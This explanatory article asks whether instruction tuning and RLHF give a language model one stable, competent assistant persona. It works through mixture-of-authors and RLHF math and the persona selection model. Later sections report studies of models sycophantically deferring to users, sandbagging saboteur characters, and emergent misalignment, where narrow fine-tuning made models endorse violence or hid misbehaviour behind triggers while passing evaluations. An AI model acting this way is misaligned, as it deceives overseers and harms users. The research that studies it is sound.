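# Whether instruction tuning and RLHF give a language model one competent assistant persona across prompts

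## Base models, chat models and the mixture over authors

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next in a passage. Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude from these networks in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of human writing. During post-training, which covers everything afterwards, developers adjust the network to answer requests as a helpful assistant would. Careless questions on the web often get careless answers, so a network trained only to predict will tend to answer a careless question carelessly. An assistant should give its best answer however the question is written. It is an open question how far post-training achieves this by giving the model one competent character that holds across prompts.

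### From prediction to an assistant

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document, the network receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next one. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Over a large corpus, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people continue a text. It does not depend on whether the text is true or helpful. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which the data are representative, training is complete and the model's probabilities equal those of human authors. A model at this stage is called a base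 model. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model, continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to topics such as John McCain, an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, replies in two sentences that Bush was president and gives the dates of his two terms. Both outputs start with the right name, but the base model's text reads like a scraped web page and Tülu's reads like a reply to a person. A base model may also never reach the answer. In another of Lambert's examples, it might follow "What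 is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a quiz sheet would. These are single illustrations rather than measurements, but they show that a poor response from a base model need not mean it lacks the knowledge.

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Developers collect example requests paired with good answers and train the model on them with the same next-token penalty as before. Lambert notes that they commonly apply the penalty only to the answers, so the model isn't trained to predict what users write. Every example follows a fixed format, the chat template, whose special tokens mark the user's turns, the assistant's turns and the developer's standing instructions (the "system" role). When someone later uses the model, the software puts the question in the same template and ends with the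 marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the most likely continuation is an assistant's reply.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, comes next. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that accounts for those choices. In the standard version,

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

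If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and an answer that leads by one point is preferred about 73% of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Instruction tuning trains the model to produce the particular tokens of a given answer, whereas RLHF scores whole answers and also discourages low-scoring ones. Many developers now add a further stage that rewards answers that pass a program's check, for instance in mathematics. Below, "chat model" means a model that has been through post-training and answers as an assistant in a dialogue.

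A base model can produce an assistant of sorts without post-training, because a helpful assistant is already among the writers whose text it can continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which argues that post-training picks out and refines one of the characters a model learned in pretraining, describes how developers used to do this. They gave a base model the opening of a transcript between a user and a helpful assistant and let it continue. One such prompt consisted of fourteen earlier conversations.

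### The mixture formula

Suppose that every text has an author of some type *a*. Let *x* be the prompt and *y* a possible answer. Then

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(y | x, a).

The factor p(a | x) is the probability that an author of type *a* wrote the prompt *x*, and p(y | x, a) is the probability that such an author would continue *x* with *y*. The sum runs over all types, so the model's prediction is an average of what different writers would put next, with more weight on the writers who fit the prompt better. By Bayes' rule, p(a | x) is proportional to p(a) · p(x | a), where p(a) is how common the type is in the training text and p(x | a) is how likely that type is to produce this prompt. Kang and colleagues write the formula with an integral over "author states", which include mood, beliefs and goals as well as identity, so one person in two moods counts as two authors.

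An invented example with two types shows the consequence. An expert answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time and a novice 40% of the time, and the two are equally common in the training text. A careful prompt is four times as likely to come from the expert, which gives the expert a weight of 0.8. A careless prompt is a little over twice as likely to come from the novice, which leaves the expert 0.3. The chance of a right answer is then

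- careful prompt: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
- careless prompt: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

Accuracy falls by 25 points, from 80% to 55%, even though the question and the model's knowledge are the same. This drop is the model's prompt-quality dependence. Log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, are often a better measure of it. In this case they fall from 1.39 to 0.20, a loss of 1.19. A model that goes from 99% to 97% loses nearly as much, 1.12, although its accuracy drops by only two points. Strong models score close to the ceiling on many tests, where raw accuracy hides effects of this size.

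The figures 0.80 and 0.55 are also chances under random sampling. If the program always takes the most probable answer, it returns the right one every time under both the careful and the careless prompt, because even 0.55 is more than half, so the change in weights doesn't affect the output.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model trained on text learns to infer properties of the context's likely author, and that these inferences influence what it generates. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described such models as simulators that can run any number of characters without being any of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this view to dialogue. They describe a dialogue agent as holding a distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game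 of twenty questions in which the agent never settles on an object but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the agent will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any probability distribution and any way of sorting authors. It becomes specific to language models only with the further claim that something inside the network tracks the author and changes the output accordingly. Andreas makes that claim. Shanahan and colleagues expressly take no position on whether a model represents its characters, and offer the picture as a vocabulary for describing behaviour.

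Andreas's best-controlled evidence comes from a toy experiment. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author: one believes a set of propositions A, one believes a different set B, and one believes everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained a small recurrent network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author and 36% only the author who believes both, close to the equal shares in the data. A linear classifier recovered the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth proposition with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, the network wrote A propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned to infer the author type, and that inference controlled the text it wrote. Andreas also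 cites a similar result for real text from Radford and colleagues (2017). In a network trained only to predict Amazon reviews, a single unit indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and forcing its value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

The closest evidence on accuracy in Andreas's survey comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the models answered truthfully about 38% of the time. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wished to be truthful, raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%. None of the prompts held any information about the test questions. Changing the apparent author therefore moved the score by nearly 40 points, though the Professor Smith prompt also stated a goal,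 which is a stronger cue than good spelling. Andreas's other well-known illustration, in which a physicist and a layman make different predictions about a falling bowling ball, is weaker support because it came from text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

Kang and colleagues, who study how to simulate human users, observe that both base models and chat models have trouble "unknowing" things. A base model imitating a poorly informed person reproduces many typical mistakes, but usually makes them less often than real people do. This observation comes from their discussion of open problems, not from an experiment. If it is right, the novice's 40% in the example should be higher for a real model, and careless prompts should hurt performance less than the simple picture predicts.

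### Three claims inside "one competent persona"

Post-training is meant to replace the mixture of authors with one helpful, competent assistant. Whether it removes the mixture, whether it produces a single assistant, and whether that assistant is helpful and competent are separate questions.

*Single default* is the claim that, unless the model is instructed otherwise, the weight is on one character, the assistant persona. A chat model that follows a developer's instruction to talk like a pirate still has a single default.

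*Full competence* is the claim that this character answers as well as the model can.

*Context independence* is the claim that the character and its competence stay the same whatever the prompt contains.

The two invented authors are enough to pull them apart.

| Model | Expert's weight, careful / careless prompt | Accuracy, careful / careless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model mixture | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.80 / 0.55 |
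| Always the expert | 1 / 1 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Always the novice | 0 / 0 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Fixed blend | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Expert until the prompt turns careless | 1 / 0.6 | 0.90 / 0.70 |

Only the model that is always the expert satisfies all three. The permanent novice has a single default and is perfectly stable, but it uses only half of the model's knowledge. The fixed blend does not vary with the prompt, but it has no single character. Equal accuracy on careful and careless prompts therefore shows context independence for those prompts, but it does not show whether the model is fully competent. The model in the last row would pass every test made up only of well-written questions.

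Full competence is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires measuring what the model can do separately from what it does. Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, which is stable underlying knowledge, from performance on a given occasion. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) applies the distinction to language models: a model may answer a prompt incorrectly even though its underlying probabilities contain the information. Katzir, whom the same paper quotes, holds that a model's behaviour is its competence, so a failure shows a lack of ability. Results on TruthfulQA favour the first view, since changing the prompt without adding facts moved the score by 20 points. In practice, the best score under any known prompt is a lower bound on what the model can do, and nobody knows how much more it can do.

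Lambert describes two versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMoE Instruct model that had largely the same pretraining but different post-training. The average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, so the earlier version did not answer as well as its base model allowed. Lambert thinks post-training generally draws out abilities the base model already has, but he limits this claim to lighter training recipes. Heavy reinforcement learning on checkable problems can teach a model to write out long chains of reasoning and raise its scores across many tests. Post-training can therefore also raise the limit on what a model can do, and a chat model that beats its base model on every prompt may still perform below its own best.

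Kang and colleagues offer a formal version of context independence. They argue that after instruction tuning, the "personality" part of the author state is largely independent of the context, which settles only other things, such as the goal of the moment. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions across several families of open models, and the results partly support the argument. When the models had to write a human user's next message, the distribution of the base models' messages came very close to that of real ones (0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable), and the instruction-tuned versions did substantially worse. This is evidence that the chat models had lost much of the range of writers. The experiment did not measure how accurately the remaining writer answers questions.

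### Who is writing and who is asking

Even a model with all its weight on one author can give answers that vary with the prompt, because *x* appears in p(y | x, a) as well as in p(a | x). A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a frightened patient. Inferring who is writing the next words (author inference) changes p(a | x), while inferring who is asking (user modelling) changes what a given author says, p(y | x, a). Andreas's formulation allows for both, since he holds that models infer the beliefs and goals of the agent that produced the context and of other agents mentioned in it.

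When a base model receives plain text, the prompt and its continuation normally have the same author, so clumsy prose in the prompt is direct evidence about the quality of what follows. A chat template attributes the clumsy prose to the user and marks the next turn as someone else's, so the prose is no longer direct evidence about the reply. A chat model may still retain some association between the two from pretraining, because in ordinary web text the way a question is phrased is also evidence about the forum it appears on, and so about who is likely to reply. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the conversation can also change the assistant more slowly, because the initial description of the assistant is brief and the growing conversation can extend or overwrite it.

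A model's assumptions about the user can also make its answers less accurate. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that several studies have found that authority implied by a user's role can make models more sycophantic, meaning readier to shift an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear. In such a case the assistant is still the same character responding to a different person, and has not turned into a novice. Stronger training toward one persona would therefore not fix the problem if that persona defers to doctors.

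A chat model that is always the assistant can produce the same results as the two-author mixture if it answers careful writers correctly 80% of the time and careless writers 55%. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which studied how non-native English affects the answers people get, found that more fluent prompts generally received better answers, and that content and mechanics (spelling and punctuation, for example) mattered more than vocabulary. Either author inference or user modelling would explain this, but a garbled question may also simply be harder to understand, which lowers p(y | x, a) for every author, including the expert. To isolate the effect of the author, an experiment has to change how the question is written while keeping its information fixed, and run the same prompts on the base model and on the chat model made from it.

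## How post-training reweights the mixture

Instruction tuning and RLHF change the mixture of authors differently. On the prompts it covers, instruction tuning replaces the model's probabilities with those of the example answers, so it can completely remove a dependence on prompt quality. RLHF multiplies the model's existing probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, and much of the dependence can remain.

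### The two objectives

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*, and let y*(x) be the good answer that developers supply for *x*. Instruction tuning minimises the average, over the training prompts, of

−ln π(y*(x) | x).

Instruction tuning uses the next-token loss from pretraining, summed over the tokens of each example answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that a model free to set any probabilities would reach the lowest loss by giving each example answer a probability of one. That minimum does not depend on the base model's probabilities, and it does not determine how the model responds to prompts outside the dataset.

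RLHF maximises, for each prompt,

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The average is over the model's own answers. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y π(y | x) · ln[π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)], which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point π_base. It is zero when the two agree and grows when the tuned model gives high probability to answers that were very unlikely under π_base. Developers include it because reward models score answers imperfectly, and Lambert describes unrestrained training on those scores as ending in repeated or nonsensical text. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving away from π_base. Many writers, including Lambert, multiply the penalty by β instead, so their β is one divided by the β here.

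The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the definition of the divergence and collect terms. The objective becomes (1/β) · [ln Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum is where π equals π*.

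*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and e^(β·r) as the strength of the evidence for each answer. With β = 3 and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the evidence favours right answers by e³, or about 20 to 1. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong KL penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the reward as certain.

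Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the reward model and trains on the raters' choices, aims for the same optimum. Lambert says that developers usually use the instruction-tuned model as π_base and measure the divergence from it, so RLHF reweights the mixture that instruction tuning leaves. The worked example below skips instruction tuning and starts from the raw base model to show the effect of the reward by itself.

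### What the reward does to each author

Putting the mixture formula into the optimum splits its effect in two. Let M_a(x) be the average of e^(β·r) over the answers that author *a* would give to prompt *x*:

M_a(x) = Σ_y p(y | x, a) · e^(β·r(x, y)).

Each author's weight becomes

p*(a | x) = p(a | x) · M_a(x) / Z(x),

so authors whose answers tend to earn more reward gain weight. Each author's own answers shift too, because p(y | x, a) becomes p(y | x, a) · e^(β·r) / M_a(x).

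In the example with two authors and β = 3, the expert's average factor is 0.9 × 20.1 + 0.1 = 18.2 and the novice's is 0.4 × 20.1 + 0.6 = 8.6.

| Before → after | Careful prompt | Careless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's weight | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.30 → 0.47 |
| Expert's accuracy | 0.90 → 0.994 | 0.90 → 0.994 |
| Novice's accuracy | 0.40 → 0.93 | 0.40 → 0.93 |
| Model's accuracy | 0.80 → 0.988 | 0.55 → 0.961 |

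Accuracy on the careless prompt rises by 41 points, but the novice still has more than half of the weight there. Most of the gain comes from the novice answering correctly more often. Increasing β further would not change this much. As β grows without limit, the ratio of the two factors approaches 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and the expert's weight on the careless prompt approaches only 0.49. A reward that depends only on correctness will therefore make the model accurate without giving it a single character, and some of its correct answers would still read as a novice's.

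The penalty keeps accuracy below 100%. At an accuracy of 0.961 on the careless prompt, the objective is 0.814, the reward of 0.961 minus a penalty of 0.147. Perfect accuracy would raise the reward to 1 but also raise the penalty to 0.199, which would lower the objective to 0.801.

### Why the gap between prompts can widen

For rewards of 0 and 1 the whole calculation reduces to one rule, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives in closed form. Tuning multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^β, so

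tuned log-odds = starting log-odds + β.

The log-odds of a correct answer rise by 3 for every prompt. The careful prompt goes from 1.39 to 4.39 and the careless one from 0.20 to 3.20, so the difference between them is still 1.19. The accuracy gap shrinks from 25 points to under 3 only because both accuracies are now close to 100%.

On a harder question, the same shift has the opposite effect. Suppose the base model answers correctly 10% of the time after a careful prompt and 2% of the time after a careless one.

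| Question | β | Careful | Careless | Accuracy gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0 (untuned) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 25 points | 1.19 |
| Easier | 3 | 0.988 | 0.961 | 3 points | 1.19 |
| Harder | 0 (untuned) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 8 points | 1.69 |
| Harder | 3 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 40 points | 1.69 |
| Harder | 6 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 9 points | 1.69 |

Tuning would appear to have nearly eliminated the effect of prompt quality if an evaluation used only the easier question, and to have made it five times larger if it used only the harder one. The difference is even larger if the program always takes the most probable answer and one wrong answer has most of the probability of error. Before tuning, the model would get the harder question wrong after either prompt. At β = 3, it would always get it right after the careful prompt and always get it wrong after the careless one.

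Dymetman's formula also gives the pressure β needed to reach a target accuracy. To reach 90%, β must be about 2.2 if the model starts at 50%, 4.4 if it starts at 10%, and 6.1 if it starts at 2%. Using a single β for all prompts therefore leaves the model much more accurate on some prompts than on others.

A β of 3 is small compared with the values used in actual training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe a penalty coefficient of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to β = 1,000. At the optimum for that setting, the model would answer even the harder question correctly almost every time after either prompt. Models still make mistakes after such training, so they evidently stop well short of the optimum, and β = 3 is best read as an indication of how far training got.

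The shift in log-odds can also differ between prompts if training stops early. Suppose each prompt has its own adjustable log-odds and training is gradient ascent on expected reward. Each prompt's log-odds then rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where *p* is its current chance of a right answer. On the harder question, p(1 − p) is 0.090 for the careful prompt and 0.020 for the careless one, so the careful prompt's log-odds at first rise more than four times as fast and the gap grows. On the easier question, the careless prompt's log-odds rise faster and the gap shrinks.

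A constant gap also requires a reward that depends only on correctness. Suppose the raters in the example add one point to any answer written in the expert's manner, whether or not it is right. At β = 3, the expert's weight on the careless prompt rises to 0.95, and accuracy becomes 0.994 on the careful prompt and 0.991 on the careless one. The log-odds gap falls from 1.19 to 0.41. Rewarding manner can therefore reduce the model's dependence on prompt quality, which rewarding correctness alone does not, provided that mainly competent authors write in that manner. RLHF could in this way produce a competent assistant persona as well as an accurate model.

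### Where the idealisation fails

If raters prefer a wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it above the right one. Tuning adds β times the reward difference, right minus wrong, to the log-odds of a right answer. If a confident mistake scores half a point more than the right answer and β = 3, tuning subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds, and accuracy in the two-author example falls to 0.47 after the careful prompt and 0.21 after the careless one. Rewards that favour agreement with the user can lower accuracy in this way.

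Errors of this kind tend to appear late in training. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and tuned a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. It is not clear how much the penalty helps. Lambert says that a higher penalty reduces this over-optimisation at a given distance from the starting model. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which explicit penalties raised the reward model's score at a given distance without raising the true reward.

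Multiplying probabilities also cannot add knowledge the model lacks. If the right answer has a starting probability of one in a million, β = 3 raises it to about one in 50,000, and reaching 50% would take a β of nearly 14. In practice the obstacle is greater than the formula suggests, because the algorithm learns from answers the model produces, and a right answer that is never sampled is never rewarded. Dymetman argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already had. In several studies he cites, tuning improved the model's results with one attempt per problem but worsened them when it had many attempts and needed only one to succeed, sometimes to below the base model's level.

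This seems to conflict with the evidence that heavy reinforcement learning raises scores across many tests. Both can be true if training on some problems teaches a way of working that carries over to others. The formula omits this effect because it treats every prompt separately, as if the model could set its probabilities for one question without affecting the others, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them.

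Dierking and colleagues tested how far a trained preference spreads across prompts. They used questions about everyday decisions in which each of two possible actions expressed one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, and trained models to choose one side. They left all questions about work and family out of training. The preference was similarly strong on those topics and on the training topics, and it also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although all the training questions were multiple-choice. The models they started from included GPT-4.1 mini, which was already a chat model, so the experiment does not show how a base model would respond. It also tested a preference, which may spread between prompts more easily than the ability to find a right answer.

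### Careless prompts in the training data

The minimum of the instruction-tuning loss doesn't depend on the base model's probabilities, so tuning can remove the base model's gap in answer quality between carefully and carelessly written prompts. If a dataset pairs both kinds of prompt with good answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives good answers to both.

If the right answer in the two-author example is a single token, the untuned model's loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.22 after the careful prompt and −ln 0.55 = 0.60 after the careless one, so the careless example produces the larger correction. Raising the expert's weight to 1 after both prompts lowers each loss to 0.11. In this dataset a badly written question is no longer evidence of a bad answer, so a model that still gave the expert less weight after a careless prompt would have a higher loss.

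A model that is always the expert and one that is the expert only after careful prompts have the same loss on a dataset of well-written prompts. Training on that dataset therefore does not favour the first model, and what happens on a careless prompt depends on how the network happens to generalise. Adding more data of the same kind does not help. According to Lambert, the instruction-tuning stage has grown from about 10,000 examples in the early recipes to about a million for Tülu 3, but the number of examples does not show how many of the prompts were garbled, hurried or confused, or whether the answers to those prompts were as good as the rest.

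There is still reason to expect some generalisation. The chat template puts the same marker before every reply, and "after this marker, answer as the expert" is a simpler rule than one that also depends on the user's spelling. A network that learned the simpler rule would apply it to careless prompts it had never seen. Experiments on whether networks learn this rule have given mixed results.

Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which instruction tuning generalised very badly. Models learned to follow directions through city streets using compass points, and were then tested with left and right. In the text-only version, accuracy per step was 80.8% before either kind of training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, and instruction tuning cut it to 1.3%. The instruction-tuned model had learned to map instructions to compass points and could no longer use left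 and right as it had before training. But that test changed the correct output, whereas a misspelled question usually has the same right answer as a tidy one. Dierking and colleagues' test on held-out topics is closer to that case, and there instruction tuning carried over well. Neither experiment varied the quality of the prompts.

Instruction tuning usually comes before RLHF, so if it removes the gap for the kinds of prompt it covers, RLHF starts with no gap there. For other kinds of prompt, RLHF starts with whatever gap remains, and a reward for correctness alone adds the same β to both sides of it.

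### Concentration on a few answers

A question often has many acceptable answers, and the optimum determines how the model divides its probability among them. GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, argue that under common settings the objective itself favours a narrow distribution, even with perfect optimisation. Their argument starts from the ratio of two answers' probabilities, in which Z(x) cancels:

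ln[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = ln[π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂)] + β · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)).

When β is large, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 1,000 it ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. When two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. A right answer that starts out 15 times as likely as an equally rewarded one is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. A good answer that starts out rare gains on a common one only if it scores higher.

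To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run produced a single number by the end, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. They then raised the reward for rarer good answers just enough to cancel the starting model's preference, and many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

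The first result is more extreme than their formula alone predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum should preserve the starting ratio, so the model would collapse completely onto one number only if that ratio was already overwhelming. Dymetman agrees that, for a large β, the optimum is the starting model restricted to its right answers with their proportions intact, but argues that real models tend to miss it. A network can easily put all its probability on one memorised answer but struggles to spread it over many in the right proportions. In his toy experiment, nine of 27 possible sequences were valid. Under strong pressure, a simple model that could not fully represent the rule put 99.6% of its probability on one valid sequence and almost none on six other valid sequences that should have had about 49% between them. He saw collapse even with a model that could represent the rule exactly,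 because of the path that training took.

Some developers drop the penalty entirely. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that, in an idealised model trained without it, the right answer with the highest starting probability eventually gets all the probability, even though all right answers earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The four works disagree about the cause, but all suggest that a model will give fewer distinct answers after training, as researchers have measured in real chat models.

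In the two-author example, such a collapse could fix a different character for each kind of prompt. Suppose the expert and the novice each have one way of wording the right answer. After the careful prompt, the base model assigns probability 0.72 to the expert's right answer and 0.08 to the novice's. After the careless prompt, it assigns 0.27 and 0.28. If tuning moves all the probability to the most likely right answer, the model always answers careful users in the expert's words and careless users in the novice's. Both answers are right, so a test of accuracy would not detect that the character depends on the prompt.

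A slight preference among the raters is enough to change the outcome. If the expert's wording earns 0.1 more, even at β = 3 its share after the careless prompt grows by a factor of 1.35 relative to the novice's, from 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the novice's. The expert's wording now leads after both prompts. Collapse then gives both kinds of user the same character, and which character they get depends on a difference in reward that the raters may hardly have noticed.

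## The assistant as a character learned in pretraining

Unlike the reweighting formula, the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues predicts how training on one kind of prompt will change answers to another. In this account, a network learns characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training selects the assistant from among them, and the assistant's traits then largely determine how a chat model behaves, even on prompts unlike any in its post-training data.

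Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the assistant to a character. An author's knowledge limits what a character can know, but a character may know less than the author, or lie. On this view, a chat model can give a wrong answer because the network lacks the knowledge, or because the assistant character lacks it or lies.

### Training examples as evidence

For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. They predict that training on the example makes the assistant more like that sort of character. In the strictest version of the idea, which they think goes somewhat too far, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset) works like Bayes' rule. If q(a) is the probability that the assistant is a character of type *a*, training on prompt *x* and answer *y* changes it to

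q_new(a) ∝ q(a) · p(y | x, a).

This rule changes q(a), which applies to every prompt, so an answer about code can alter later answers about medicine. The RLHF optimum instead updates the answers to a single prompt.

Suppose q gives 99% to a conscientious programmer and 1% to a saboteur. When a user asks for ordinary code, the programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. Training on one answer with a hole raises the saboteur's share from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters might comply 90% of the time. The two answers would then be equally likely from either character, so the saboteur's share would stay at 1%. Real training changes a network in much smaller steps, but this model predicts a shift in the same direction.

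Some of the supporting evidence comes from training on descriptions of an assistant's behaviour rather than demonstrations of it. In an experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training data included no German replies. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. Their result is direct evidence that the assistant inherits traits from characters in the pretraining text.

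### Emergent misalignment

The best-known test of the idea is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model then recommended violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational.

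The code in the educational version is still insecure, so the framing should have made little difference if training on bad code simply made the network worse in general. Marks and colleagues describe the deliberate use of this effect as inoculation prompting. Developers rewrite the training prompt to explicitly request the insecure code, and the trained model does not become broadly harmful. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where the answer is equally likely from either character.

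An explanation without characters is also possible. An explicit request gives the network a simple cue to associate with the insecure code, so it may learn a rule that applies only when the cue is present. The difference would show up in contexts that resemble the training prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues found that some interventions against emergent misalignment hide it. The models passed standard evaluations but still behaved badly when the context contained certain triggers. Such an assistant would have a good default character, but its character would still depend on context.

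*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in several fields, like fine-tuning it on insecure code, made it broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Further fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. These results came from synthetic data. With data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

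The same study examined the network's features, patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to a concept. One, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made harmful behaviour more common, and weakening it made that behaviour rarer. Marks and colleagues point out that the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a character type the network already had.

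Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. They scored eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. Training on matched datasets with good answers produced almost no misalignment, but the effect of training on bad answers varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. Qwen's low score may reflect the training method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

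Their results also weaken the original example, because insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00, averaged over the eight models, on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. The wider test still found more discrimination after the same training, so the eight questions missed part of the effect. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A single "evil" character could not produce such varied profiles. The persona selection model can accommodate them if each dataset favours a different character, though that makes the model harder to refute.

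Researchers have not settled on an explanation for the effect. Besides the persona account, Domingues and colleagues list two other possibilities, that the effect depends on the intent or context implied by the training data, or that it depends on properties of the training process. Because each account is based on different models and datasets, they argue that existing results are not enough to choose between them.

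### Wrong answers and broad competence

If wrong answers are evidence about a character, they should affect competence as well as conduct. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example starts as the expert with probability 0.99, and each wrong answer in the training data is six times as likely to come from the novice. After three wrong answers, the probability that the assistant is the expert falls to 0.31, and its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.56 on every subject, including those absent from the training data.

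Another candidate is a saboteur, who knows the answer and gives a wrong one on purpose. Novices are often right, so they are unlikely to give a long run of wrong answers. The probability of ten wrong answers in a row is 0.006 for the novice and 0.60 for a saboteur who errs 95% of the time. A dataset in which every answer is wrong therefore fits a saboteur better than a novice, though a mixture of right and wrong answers would fit the novice better.

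One result does show factual accuracy changing outside the trained subject. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then also gave 38 as the number of US states. They interpret this as the training having made the assistant a nineteenth-century character. The network presumably still had the modern figure, but the character it was imitating would not have known it.

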